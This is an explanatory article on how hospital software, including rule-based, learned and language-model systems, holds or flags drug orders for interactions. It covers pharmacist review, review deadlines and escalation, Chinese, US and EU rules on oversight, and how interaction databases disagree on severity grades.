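# When Hospital AI Holds a Drug Order: Review Deadlines, Physician Alerts and Drug-Interaction Severity

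## How a hospital checks a drug order before release

A drug order is a clinician's instruction to give a hospital patient a named drug at a set dose, by a set route, at set times. Where records are electronic, software called a screening system checks each new order against the patient's recorded information, such as other drugs, allergies and kidney function. The system may use fixed rules, a learned model or a language model. In many hospitals a pharmacist then reviews the order before a nurse can give the drug. When the screening system detects a dangerous combination, it can show an alert, a message that warns a clinician without necessarily stopping the order. It can also place a hold, which blocks dispensing until someone reviews the order or a time limit expires.

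A hold on a drug order prevents harm only if someone competent responds before the delay hurts the patient, and only if holds are rare enough that people still read them. Meeting one condition makes the other harder to meet, and how much harder depends on the drugs, the patient and who is on duty.

### One order, from prescription to bedside

For example, a 74-year-old woman takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, for an irregular heartbeat. She is admitted to hospital with a urinary infection. At 10 p.m. a doctor orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic combination that strengthens warfarin's effect.

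Whether software catches this depends on the list of drugs she takes at home, which a nurse or pharmacist draws up on admission, normally from two sources. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023) compared American hospitals with Helsinki University Hospital, where the previous record system stored home medicines as free text and staff could easily skip making the list. A check that matches coded entries will probably miss a warfarin prescription that someone typed into a comment box.

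The hospital's system can first interrupt a drug order when the doctor signs it on screen. The mildest interruption is a passive notice, which the doctor can ignore. A soft stop usually requires only an acknowledgement. A hard stop is a block the prescriber cannot dismiss alone. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, gives calling a pharmacist or specialist as an example of how to lift one. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses "hard-stop" for something much weaker, an alert that the prescriber must respond to before moving on. An override is a clinician's decision to proceed despite an alert, such as signing an order after reading a warning about warfarin.

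The order then goes to a pharmacist for order verification, the review of a drug order before the drug is released. The pharmacist checks the dose, route and duration against the patient's age, weight, kidney function, allergies and other drugs. A hold at this step keeps the order from moving on to dispensing. American hospitals verify nearly all orders in advance, with exceptions for emergencies and drugs given in a physician's presence. According to Shermock and colleagues, most Finnish hospitals check only selected orders, on weekdays and after the fact, so a nurse may already have given the drug. Helsinki has begun to verify some orders in advance, and after investigations of severe ordering errors, doctors and nurses there now want the service on weekends too.

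How a drug reaches the patient determines which step a hold physically blocks. *The impact of pharmacists' interventions within the Closed Loop Medication Management process* describes the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf, where pharmacists check electronic prescriptions and release them to a central pharmacy that packs single doses. Without that release, the pharmacy does not pack the dose. The adult intensive care unit is an exception. It prescribes in a different program that has a rudimentary dose check but no other automatic checks, and pharmacists do not validate its new prescriptions daily.

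The alternative is a ward cabinet, a computer-controlled set of drawers near the patients. *The Impact of Technology on Safe Medicines Use and Pharmacy Practice* reports that American hospitals adopted cabinets partly because daily bins of drugs from the pharmacy went out of date whenever a doctor changed an order. A cabinet linked to the patient record opens only for verified orders, so a hold keeps the drawer shut. Few hospitals can rely on cabinets for every drug. *Reducing Medication Errors by Adopting Automatic Dispensing Cabinets in Critical Care Units* describes intensive care units where the cabinets stocked 253 of the 760 drugs in use and the rest still came from the pharmacy.

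Nurses can also take some drugs from a cabinet before a pharmacist has looked at the order, such as an antidote or a drug for putting in a breathing tube. Hospitals call this skipping of verification an override, the same term they use for rejecting an alert. American hospitals restrict cabinet overrides to urgently needed drugs. Helsinki had not yet restricted them at the time of the comparison.

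At the bedside, the nurse scans a barcode to confirm the patient, drug, dose, time and route. If the drug runs through a smart pump, soft and hard limits on dose and rate can interrupt again. Neither check would protect the woman on warfarin. The scanner only checks that the nurse is following the order, so a wrong order followed correctly will pass. For this reason, Shermock and colleagues treat verification as the crucial defence.

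### Who has the final decision

Software rarely makes the final decision on a drug order. The prescriber is responsible for the order and the pharmacist controls its release, so in practice they settle a disputed order by phone. How much authority each has varies by country. In the French hospital described in *Chronology of prescribing error during the hospital stay*, the physician was entirely responsible for the prescription. The pharmacist had to warn the prescriber of a problem but could change little beyond swapping one product for another with the same active ingredient. American pharmacists have more leverage because a nurse cannot take a routine drug from the cabinet until verification is complete, and hospital inspectors expect that review. Nurses with enough experience to notice a problem can also question an order before giving the drug. In Helsinki, a shortage of experienced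 nurses was one reason staff came to value the pharmacists' check.

### A slow interaction and a fast one

A drug interaction occurs when one drug changes the effect of another. Warfarin blocks the enzyme that activates vitamin K, which the body needs to make clotting factors II, VII, IX and X. Doctors monitor warfarin's effect with a blood test called the international normalized ratio (INR). The target is usually 2 to 3, and a higher number means slower clotting.

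*Warfarin and Antibiotics*, a narrative review by Vega, Smith and colleagues (2023), describes two ways that sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim raises the INR in patients taking warfarin. The antibiotic disturbs the gut bacteria that produce vitamin K, and it inhibits CYP2C9, an enzyme that breaks warfarin down. Sulfamethoxazole is the component that inhibits CYP2C9, according to the label text on DrugCentral, a drug information database. *Warfarin + Sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim*, a decision table for this drug pair by Malone, Horn and colleagues, adds that the antibiotic also displaces warfarin from proteins in the blood.

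The interaction between warfarin and an antibiotic does not cause bleeding within hours, because warfarin has a half-life of about 30 hours and the body takes time to use up its vitamin K and existing clotting factors. Vega and colleagues report a study by Schelleman and others that tracked hospital admissions for gastrointestinal bleeding by time since the patient started the antibiotic. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a bleed with those in a reference group, was 1.46 in the first five days, 2.54 on days 6 to 10 and 2.04 on days 11 to 15. By days 16 to 20 it fell to 1.18, with a confidence interval that included 1, meaning no difference.

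These figures are observational, and illness could account for some of the bleeding, since people who take antibiotics are sick. A comparison of antibiotics by Fischer and others, also in Vega and colleagues' review, partly addresses this concern. Among older warfarin users, the odds of upper-gut bleeding were 2.80 times as high with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole as with amoxicillin or ampicillin.

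There is time to act. Malone and colleagues recommend substituting another antibiotic first. If that isn't possible, they recommend cutting the warfarin dose by 10 to 25% and testing the INR more often. They also advise extra caution for patients over 65. A substitute antibiotic may still carry some risk. Their table lists levofloxacin among the antibiotics that seem less risky, but Vega and colleagues cite a series of 30 hospital patients in whom the INR rose significantly on levofloxacin.

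The opioid painkiller meperidine, by contrast, can cause coma, respiratory failure or serotonin syndrome when combined with a monoamine oxidase inhibitor, a class of drugs that includes some older antidepressants. Serotonin syndrome is a toxic excess of the signalling chemical serotonin that causes agitation, rigid muscles and sometimes a dangerous fever. Symptoms generally begin within several hours to a few days. Pfizer's label for injectable meperidine forbids the combination and forbids giving meperidine for 14 days after the patient stops the other drug.

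*Conundrums in neurology*, a meta-analysis of published cases of serotonin syndrome, includes onset times for 236 patients, of whom 27.5% fell ill within six hours. The share was 52.2% among patients who received the drugs quickly or in large doses, including overdoses, and 11.8% among those whose doctors had raised or switched doses gradually. An injection on a hospital ward looks more like the first group, though the cases cover many drug combinations besides this one.

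The best-known case is that of Libby Zion, who died in 1984 at age 18, within eight hours of admission. A later case report, *Serotonin Syndrome Triggered by an Interaction Between Opioid Analgesics and Cobicistat*, cautiously attributes her death to meperidine and the antidepressant phenelzine, among other drugs. *Pronounced Declines in Meperidine in the US* reports that about 60% of American physicians prescribed meperidine for acute pain in 1987. Its use has since dropped sharply, so the combination is now more a useful example than a daily concern.

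Drug references summarize such facts in a severity grade, which ranks how much harm an interaction can do, with levels such as contraindicated, major, moderate or minor. Meperidine with a monoamine oxidase inhibitor is contraindicated, while the label advises caution for warfarin with the antibiotic. But the grade doesn't show how quickly the harm can occur, which matters at least as much for a hold. A pharmacist who reviews the warfarin order at eight the next morning, after a dose or two, can still change the antibiotic or arrange blood tests, but reviewing the meperidine order then may be too late to prevent harm.

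### When nobody answers

Suppose the software holds an antibiotic order at 22:10 while the night pharmacist is busy with a cardiac arrest. The hospital needs a review deadline, by which a reviewer must answer the hold, and a plan for when nobody answers in time. Under timed release, the order proceeds once the deadline passes. Under escalation, the hold passes to other people, such as the on-call physician, in a set sequence and at set times. A hospital can also combine the two, or it can leave the order blocked indefinitely, though that is sometimes a bad choice.

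Releasing a drug order too early can expose the patient to a drug interaction, but holding it too long leaves her untreated. For a bloodstream infection, the delay could be the greater danger. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites a near-hard stop that caused clinically important delays to treatment.

If the system asks a human about everything, the reviewer has to read many alerts that don't matter. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that point to a real problem for the patient. If 10 of a week's 100 alerts do, the value is 10%, and the reviewer has read the other 90 unnecessarily. People can disagree about what counts as a real problem. Bauer, Busse and colleagues, in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, assess separately whether an alert's content is correct and whether it is relevant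 to the patient. A warning about warfarin and an interacting antibiotic is pharmacologically correct even when the doctor has already cut the dose and booked an INR test for the morning, but it is then of little use.

People who receive many such messages of little value become less attentive to alerts, a problem called alert fatigue. Studies have found that clinicians override anywhere from about half to nearly all drug safety alerts. Drug Topics (2026) reports research in which excessive and poorly relevant alerts also frustrated pharmacists, with allergy and disease checks rated worse than drug–drug checks. In extreme cases, people turn the software off. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Digital systems in general practice could reduce medication errors* reports that in January 2026 NHS England raised alert fatigue in connection with a disabled decision-support system that may have contributed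 to a death from paracetamol overdose.

### Rules, learned models and language models

Most of the literature calls screening software by a broader term, "clinical decision support". *Clinical decision support tools in pharmacy practice* (Marshall, 2026) uses the term for tools that bring together patient information, clinical knowledge and evidence at the point of care. These tools use considerably different methods, which produce different kinds of mistakes.

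The oldest method is the fixed rule. If the chart lists warfarin and someone orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the software shows a warning with a preset severity grade. Anyone can read the rule and predict what it will do. A crude rule shows the same warning for a frail patient with an INR of 4 as for a patient whose doctor is already managing the risk, so better rules add conditions such as age or a recent test result. Rules can also break without anyone noticing. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists faulty logic, wrong knowledge content, interface faults and conflicts between alerts among the causes, and an ordinary software release can trigger these problems.

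Developers build a learned model by fitting it to past orders instead of writing the rules by hand. *High alert drugs screening using gradient boosting classifier* describes such a model for high-alert drugs, those with which an error does the most harm, at a hospital in Chiang Mai, Thailand. The hospital already had a pharmacist compare inpatients' paper and electronic prescriptions and a nurse check them again, but errors persisted. Gradient boosting combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it. A learned model can pick up combinations of dose, diagnosis and test results that no rule writer thought of, but it can also treat risky habits as normal. If doctors at a hospital have often prescribed warfarin with an antibiotic that interacts with it, a model that looks for unusual orders may well not flag the combination. *Integrating clinical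 decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a narrative review by Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026), also cites earlier work in which clinical prediction models commonly fitted their training data too closely and developers seldom reported tests at other sites.

A language model, the technology behind chatbots, takes text as input and generates text. It can help screen orders because much of the deciding information is in free-text notes, such as that the patient stopped warfarin last Tuesday or bled on this antibiotic two years ago. A rule that reads only coded fields misses both. But a language model is less predictable than a rule. It can state a wrong dose or an invented interaction in fluent, confident prose, and depending on its settings, it may answer the same question differently on a second run. A hospital can also use a language model to sort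 the alerts that a set of rules generates, but then an error by the model can hide a correct warning.

### Kinds of evidence

Laws and professional standards establish what a hospital must do, but not whether patients do better as a result. Expert gradings of a drug pair record informed judgement. They matter most when there is little patient data, which is also when experts have the most room to disagree. A hospital can calculate a threshold for holding an order from the chance of harm, its timing and the consequences of delay. The threshold is only as reliable as those estimates, but calculating it shows which of them most affect the decision.

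Hospital records contain large amounts of data on alerts, overrides and timing, but someone has to read the charts to tell whether an override was careless or sensible. Incident reports show how failures unfold but not reliably how often they happen. Alruwaili and colleagues cite an analysis of American safety reports in which the reporting systems attributed too few incidents to the record software. Timing studies measure how long people take to answer, and if the review deadline is shorter than that, most holds will go unanswered.

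Randomised trials assign clinicians or patients to an alert by chance, so they provide the strongest evidence that the alert caused a difference. Such trials are scarce for some alert designs. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* includes no randomised trials of passive alerts, although every study of them it covers had a positive result. Tests of AI systems usually compare a model's answers with those of experts on a prepared set of orders, which measures accuracy but not what happens on a ward. American academic hospitals are experimenting with AI in medication management, and Shermock and colleagues note that not all of these innovations go through clinical trials.

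## What laws and professional standards require

China and the United States both require a pharmacist to review most hospital drug orders before release. Neither country's main rules set a limit in minutes for that review, and they barely address orders that nobody reviews. Separate rules on medical software and AI apply to the screening system, and mainly concern whether a clinician can check and overrule its advice.

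### China: no dispensing without approval

China's health authorities issued a national standard for prescription review, *医疗机构处方审核规范*, in 2018. It binds larger hospitals and covers ward orders as well as outpatient prescriptions. Under Article 4, a hospital may not charge for or dispense any prescription until it passes review. Article 6 gives the pharmacist first responsibility. Software may assist, but a pharmacist must personally check whatever it flags or cannot assess. It is less clear how far software may clear the rest, because Article 6 requires pharmacists to go through every item, while Article 16 has hospitals spot-check prescriptions that the system reviewed.

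Under Article 7, the pharmacist's response depends on how bad the problem is. If a drug seems unsuitable, the pharmacist tells the doctor and suggests a change. If the doctor refuses, the pharmacist records the disagreement and the hospital includes the prescription in a later audit. For a seriously irrational prescription or an outright error, the pharmacist must refuse to dispense, inform the doctor promptly and report the case. The standard does not define "serious", so each hospital has to decide which drug interactions justify a refusal.

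The standard sets no deadline more specific than "promptly." Under Article 12, the pharmacist contacts the doctor about a faulty prescription, and the doctor's confirmed or rewritten version goes through review again. If the doctor doesn't reply, the drug stays in the pharmacy, with no exception for urgent care. Article 9 requires a contingency plan for system failures, which would cover a crashed server but not a pharmacist who is busy helping to treat a cardiac arrest. Hospitals must also track how many prescriptions pharmacists review, how often they intervene and how many prescriptions are reasonable, but are not required to track response time.

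Article 4, read literally, would delay the first antibiotic dose for a patient in septic shock just as it delays a routine tablet. Hospitals presumably avoid this by keeping emergency drugs on the ward, so nobody has to dispense them when they are needed.

*Information Audit of Outpatient and Emergency Prescriptions in Healthcare Institutions*, a Chinese expert consensus by Cui, Dong, Wang and colleagues, describes a more detailed workflow. Software checks each prescription before the patient pays. Prescriptions that pass go straight to printing. If a prescription is "forbidden", the software blocks it and requires the doctor to change it, with no pharmacist involved. A pharmacist reviews the other prescriptions that fail and returns unacceptable ones to the doctor online. If the doctor refuses to change a returned prescription, the doctor and pharmacist both sign it, and the hospital audits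 it later.

The double signature settles what happens to the drug after the doctor refuses, which Article 7 leaves open. It also makes the two clinicians jointly responsible on the record. But the workflow has no equivalent for a forbidden order, so even if the rule is wrong for a particular patient, the doctor can only change the prescription. Staff can apply to revise a rule, but the revision needs review and approval, which is unlikely to happen in time for an emergency patient.

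Cui and colleagues specify no review time and no exception for emergencies, although their consensus covers emergency departments. They want hospitals to reduce false alarms and avoid "warning fatigue", and they want the system to share each reviewer's name, result and audit time with other software. A hospital that followed this advice would have the data to set a review deadline.

The newest Chinese text, the Shandong Pharmacists Association (山东省药师协会) consultation draft *医疗机构处方审核与点评工作规范* (2026), keeps the 2018 sequence of review, contact with the doctor and repeat review. It requires software that can review prescriptions in real time and send feedback to doctors promptly, but again sets no time limit in minutes and no rule for unanswered reviews. It also extends review services to groups of affiliated hospitals, so a pharmacist at a large hospital might cover a small one that has no pharmacist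 on duty at night.

### The United States: pharmacist review, with exceptions

American hospitals have a financial reason to follow review standards. Shermock and colleagues explain that a hospital must pass quality surveys before the federal government will pay for patients on its insurance programmes. The Joint Commission, a private accreditation body, carries out many of these surveys. The federal condition on pharmacy services requires hospitals, in broad terms, to control and distribute drugs according to accepted standards of practice and the law, and accreditation standards add detail.

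The Joint Commission rewrote and renumbered its hospital requirements from January 2026. According to Joint Commission Perspectives (2025), this was meant to clarify which requirements come from federal conditions and which go further. Pharmacist review before dispensing used to be in MM.05.01.01. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance software, lists it under MM.11.01.01, a standard on managing drugs according to law and accepted practice. In *Accreditation 360* (2025), a Joint Commission training webinar on the change, the presenters said the key concepts remain the same.

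Under the old numbering, the Joint Commission required reviewers to check each order for allergies, interactions, dose, route, relevant laboratory results, duplicate treatment and other contraindications. Surveyors recorded moderate- or high-risk failures of this check in 13 (6%) of 212 full surveys between January 2021 and May 2022. Pharmacy Purchasing & Products' *Survey Compliance Challenges from The Joint Commission* reports that surveyors also want to see a pharmacist reviewing orders at all times wherever the standard requires it, and that they often visit recovery rooms and cancer units.

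The exceptions for emergencies and for drugs given in a physician's presence are long-standing. Relias Media's *Here's how JCAHO defines compliance* describes an older standard, MM 4.10, which required review before anyone took a drug from ward stock or a cabinet unless an independent practitioner controlled the process. Emergency medicine groups objected to the standard. The exception makes sense when a physician orders a drug and stays with the patient, because the physician can respond at once if the drug causes harm. But the physician may not know about an interaction, and the exception removes the check most likely to catch it.

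For small hospitals, the most relevant rule is NPG.14.01.01 in the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025). When the pharmacy is closed, a health professional whom the hospital considers qualified reviews orders instead. As soon as a pharmacist is available or the pharmacy opens, a pharmacist reviews every order from that period. The rule provides for an absent reviewer when the pharmacy is closed, but not when it is open and the only pharmacist is too busy to answer. It also works better for slow interactions, such as the one with warfarin, than for fast ones.

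The same rule requires a written policy on dispensing cabinets that states which overrides the hospital will check for appropriateness and how often. The hospital need not check them all. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a nonprofit that studies medication errors, goes further in its cabinet guidelines and advises hospitals to allow overrides only when waiting for a pharmacist could harm the patient. This principle also suits AI holds on drug orders because it ties the permitted delay to the patient's condition, though a nurse at the bedside still has to judge how long the patient can safely wait.

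Accreditation standards also require staff to clarify concerns about an order, the duty closest to resolving a disputed hold. Hospitals often fail to do this. In its webinar, the Joint Commission counted 223 findings on this point in recent hospital surveys, the second-highest total in the medication chapter after failures to give drugs as ordered (720). These counts of inspectors' findings don't measure how many unclear orders reached patients.

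### The deadline for critical test results

American hospitals must already set time limits for another kind of urgent message, the report of a critical test result. A result is critical if it is so far outside the normal range that the patient's life may be in danger. Under NPG.01.02.01, the Joint Commission requires written procedures that define which results are critical, who reports them to whom, and how soon after a result becomes available they must report it. The hospital must then evaluate whether staff report results on time. When the requirement had an earlier number, the Joint Commission (2024) explained that the responsible clinician should get the result within a set time so that treatment can start promptly.

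The Joint Commission lets each hospital set its own time limits for reporting critical results, provided that it writes them down and checks its own performance. A hospital could allow 15 minutes for one result and an hour for another. The same approach would suit drug holds, except that the time limit would need to run until a physician answers. If it ended when someone reported the hold, as it does for critical results, a message to an on-call physician's phone might satisfy the rule while the order stayed on hold.

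In the warfarin case, if the antibiotic raised the woman's INR to a level the hospital defines as critical, the laboratory would have a fixed time to report it. Oddly, the pharmacist has no deadline for questioning the order, even though doing so could have prevented the high INR.

The Joint Commission's rule on clinical alarms, NPG.01.05.01, is another possible model. Hospitals must identify their most important alarm signals, considering the risk if nobody responds and whether unnecessary signals add to alarm fatigue. They must also write down who may change an alarm's settings or turn it off. Hospitals mostly apply such rules to devices like bedside monitors, but a hospital could reasonably apply them to its drug alerts too, especially since someone can otherwise disable decision support without anyone in charge clearly deciding to do so.

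### When screening software becomes a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. A 2016 law excluded certain decision support software, according to the FDA's page for *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on which of this software is still a device. The agency issued a revision on January 6, 2026, and replaced it on January 29 with the version that Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes. The guidance is not legally binding, but developers plan around it because it shows how the FDA interprets the law.

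Decision support software is exempt from device regulation only if it meets four criteria. Two concern the information the software handles, and a drug interaction checker that uses medication lists and ordinary patient data should meet them. The other two matter more here, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) quotes the statutory wording. Under Criterion 3, the software must support a health professional or make recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Under Criterion 4, the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

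The FDA's 2022 guidance treated time-critical decisions as a problem under Criterion 3. In 2026 the agency moved the issue to Criterion 4, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, says the reason is that a clinician who must act quickly lacks time to check the basis of the software's advice.

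Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* argues that the move did not exempt time-critical software, although some readers concluded that it did. It cites an example in the guidance, software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, which the FDA still treats as a device. The revision therefore seems to have little practical effect. Covington also notes that the FDA has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

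That gap matters because one system may check both slow and fast drug interactions. With warfarin and an antibiotic, the pharmacist has time to read the rule and look up the evidence. A held injection of meperidine may need an answer within minutes if the patient is in severe pain. A hospital that sets a very short review deadline could strengthen the case for treating its software as a device, since the deadline shows how little time the reviewer has.

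Time is only part of the criterion. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers disclose the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and a plain-language account of how they built and validated the algorithm. A fixed rule can easily meet this standard by showing the drug pair, the severity grade and the source. Meeting it is harder for a learned model whose score depends on hundreds of past orders. A language model can produce a readable explanation, but that explanation may not reflect what determined its answer.

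### Does an automatic hold count as decision support?

An alert that shows an interaction and suggests another antibiotic fits the FDA's description of decision support well. A hold is harder to classify because it stops the order from proceeding. Frier Levitt emphasizes that exempt software must not replace or direct the clinician's judgement. A summary in the National Law Review distinguishes options from commands, and a hold functions as a command until it is lifted.

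A developer could answer that American hospitals already keep routine orders locked until a pharmacist verifies them. If the hold only marks an order for closer attention, and the pharmacist can see the reason and release the drug, the pharmacist still makes the decision. This argument seems fairly strong for a rule-based hold with enough time for review.

The argument that a hold is exempt decision support is weaker if the software blocks an order that a pharmacist has already approved, or if nobody on duty can lift the block, because the software is then overruling a clinician, at least temporarily. An article in the National Law Review reports that the FDA will consider the level of automation and time pressure when it judges whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation. Both factors count against an automatic hold on an urgent drug. Most likely, some holds remain exempt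 decision support and others make the software a device, depending on who can release the order and how quickly they must act.

Device status would bring the software under FDA oversight, and the developer might have to provide evidence of safety before selling it. That status would not make a hold illegal or give the hospital a review deadline.

### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A drug-screening system could count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside certification.

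For a hold, someone must be able to reverse it in practice. A release button that only a daytime pharmacist can use would provide poor oversight at 10 p.m. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no response time. The duties for high-risk systems are also not yet in force, because the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is for AI in products that already need certification under other EU law, which includes many medical devices.

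### What hospitals must decide for themselves

The table compares the rules on the four points that matter most for a held order.

| Rule | Reviewer | Exception | Deadline | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, 2018 standard | Pharmacist | None | None; "promptly" for refusals | Drug stays undispensed |
| Cui and colleagues, expert consensus | Software, then pharmacist for orders that fail | None | None | No rule; patient cannot collect the drug |
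| 山东省药师协会, 2026 Shandong draft | Pharmacist | None | None in the text | No rule in the text |
| US order review, pharmacy open | Pharmacist | Emergencies; physician present | None | No specific rule; routine drugs stay locked |
| Joint Commission, pharmacy closed | Professional chosen by the hospital | Applies only while the pharmacy is closed | Pharmacist follows up as soon as available | No specific rule |
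| Joint Commission, critical results | Recipient chosen by the hospital | None listed | Hospital sets it in writing | Left to the hospital |
| FDA, 2026 guidance | Clinician who can check the basis | Time-critical software usually counts as a device | None | No rule |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Person able to overrule the system | Applies only to high-risk systems | None | No rule |

Timed release fits poorly with the review rules in China and the United States. If software holds an order that no pharmacist has reviewed, releasing it after an hour allows the drug to be dispensed without review, which Article 4 forbids in China. In the United States, the release would need an exception to the review requirement, and a missed deadline alone doesn't make an order an emergency. Timed release is easier to justify when a pharmacist has already verified the order and the software adds a second block,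 for example after a new blood result. Timed release would also conflict less with the after-the-fact review used in most Finnish hospitals.

Escalation raises fewer legal problems, but the next person on the call list must have the authority to settle the question. An on-call physician can cancel the antibiotic or choose another one, but in a Chinese hospital a pharmacist must still review and approve the order after the physician confirms or rewrites it. If the list includes only physicians, the hospital could get a quick answer and still be unable to dispense the drug. A second pharmacist, perhaps at an affiliated hospital, would be more useful.

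Responsibility for writing these policies also differs by country. Article 8 of the Chinese standard requires the hospital to write or approve the rules inside its screening software, and each rule needs a clear clinical source. In the United States, the Joint Commission's LD.13.01.09 makes the medical staff responsible for developing policies to minimize drug errors, unless they delegate this to the pharmacy. NPG.02.03.01 also requires hospitals to assess the risks of one high-risk process at least every 18 months. A hospital could choose its drug holds for that assessment and test what happens when the first person called does not answer.

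## How experts grade an interaction against the patient's condition

Neither the law nor accreditation rules list the interactions that justify a hold, so most hospitals start from purchased severity grades. A few companies produce most of the interaction data in American screening systems. Tilson, Hines and colleagues explain in *Recommendations for Selecting Drug-Drug Interactions for Clinical Decision Support* that each company has its own way of judging how much an interaction matters. The resulting grade describes two drugs and takes little account of the patient.

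### How a drug pair gets its grade

Graders consider how the drugs interact, how good the evidence is and what harm could follow. One drug may change the amount of another in the blood, as sulfamethoxazole does with warfarin, or the effects of two drugs may add up, as when both raise potassium. Tilson and colleagues note that most clinical evidence comes from case reports and studies of drug levels, which allow only rough estimates of how often patients are harmed.

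Micromedex, a subscription database, rates an interaction's severity separately from the evidence for it, so a poorly documented interaction can still be rated major. The severity grades are contraindicated, major, moderate and minor. *Potential drug–drug interactions of frequently prescribed medications in long COVID* describes a major interaction as one that may threaten life or require treatment to prevent serious harm. *Comparing Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Companion Animal Medications Using Two Electronic Databases* lists the evidence ratings. "Excellent" means that controlled studies have clearly confirmed the interaction, and "fair" means that documentation is poor but pharmacology gives reason to suspect the interaction.

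Lexicomp, another subscription database, grades interactions with letters that mostly indicate what the clinician should do. *Retrospective cohort observation on psychotropic drug-drug interaction and identification utility* lists them: A for no known interaction, B for no action, C for monitoring, D for considering a change of treatment and X for avoiding the combination. Drugs.com, a free website, grades interactions as major, moderate or minor. It has no contraindicated grade, so a hospital that used its scale and held only contraindicated pairs would hold no orders.

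Tilson and colleagues prefer the term "seriousness" to "severity", because a headache can be severe without being serious. By seriousness they mean how much harm a reaction can do. In *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013) report one expert's view that the grade should be higher when an easy substitute exists, since there is less reason to accept any risk. That is sensible prescribing advice, but the grade would then measure more than harm.

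### The same pair, different grades

Databases disagree first about which drug pairs to list. Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions*, compared First DataBank, Micromedex and Multum. Together, the three listed 8.6 million different pairs of drug products, of which 79% appeared in only one database and 5% in all three. On the same prescriptions, First DataBank would have produced 25 alerts per 1,000, Micromedex 145 and Multum 84. Changing suppliers could therefore multiply the workload of a hospital's pharmacists even if its prescriptions stayed the same.

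A European comparison, *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources*, had a similar result. Of the 121,351 drug pairs listed in the British National Formulary, the French Thesaurus or Micromedex, 78% appeared in only one source.

When databases do list the same pair, they often grade it differently. Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, checked 130 outpatient prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates. Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com together flagged 1,143 pairs, but only 107 appeared in all three. Of those 107, Micromedex rated 65 as major, Drugs.com 24 and Lexicomp 17. All three gave the same grade to 39 pairs. Agreement on severity, measured by kappa, was 0.16, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

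| Drug pair | Micromedex | Lexicomp | Drugs.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atorvastatin (for cholesterol) and dabigatran (an anticoagulant) | Major; avoid | Minor; no action | Minor; no action |
| Amiodarone (for heart rhythm) and clopidogrel (prevents clots) | Major; avoid | Minor; no action | Moderate; monitor |
| Diclofenac (a painkiller) and rivaroxaban (an anticoagulant) | Major; monitor | Minor; monitor | Moderate; monitor |
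| Spironolactone and valsartan (both can raise potassium) | Moderate; monitor | Major; monitor | Major; monitor closely |
| Digoxin (for the heart) and amiodarone | Major; reduce dose | Major; change treatment | Major; reduce dose |

Three subscription drug-interaction references grade diclofenac with rivaroxaban differently, but all advise monitoring the patient. The difference in grades would matter little to a pharmacist who reads the advice. Software that holds every order with a major interaction would hold this one if the hospital subscribed to the reference that grades it as major, and release it under either of the other two.

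Some of the disagreement may have arisen because Shareef and colleagues had to translate three sets of terms into one scale. Fung and colleagues found more agreement than disagreement on severity, especially for contraindicated pairs. The two results are compatible, since no database classified any of the 107 pairs in the Emirates study as contraindicated. Databases seem to agree most on the few combinations that almost nobody should receive and least on the many in the middle of the severity scale.

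Drug-interaction references can differ widely in how they rate severity. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* found that Stockley's, a British reference work, rated 37.4% of its detected interactions as severe, compared with 0.9% for the Swiss database MediQ. Stockley's rated 110 pairs as severe that MediQ rated as mild.

### Short lists of interactions that should always interrupt

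One response to this disagreement is to have experts choose a short list of interactions that every hospital uses. The US government's health IT office commissioned work on such a list in 2010. The panel described in *High-priority drug–drug interactions for use in electronic health records* (Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues, 2012) included database companies, vendors of record software, academic hospitals, and government and private bodies concerned with medicines.

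The panel narrowed a list of 31 high-risk interactions to 15. For each candidate, it considered the likely harm, existing severity grades, the strength of the evidence, factors that predispose patients to harm, and whether doctors could monitor the patient or use another drug. An entry can cover whole drug classes, such as amphetamines with monoamine oxidase inhibitors. *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* counts 360 pairs of individual drugs across the 15 entries.

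The panel regarded these combinations as contraindicated but did not claim the list was complete. It said the severity of other interactions may depend on the patient's condition or the timing of the doses. Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole fits better in this second group, because doctors can often manage the risk.

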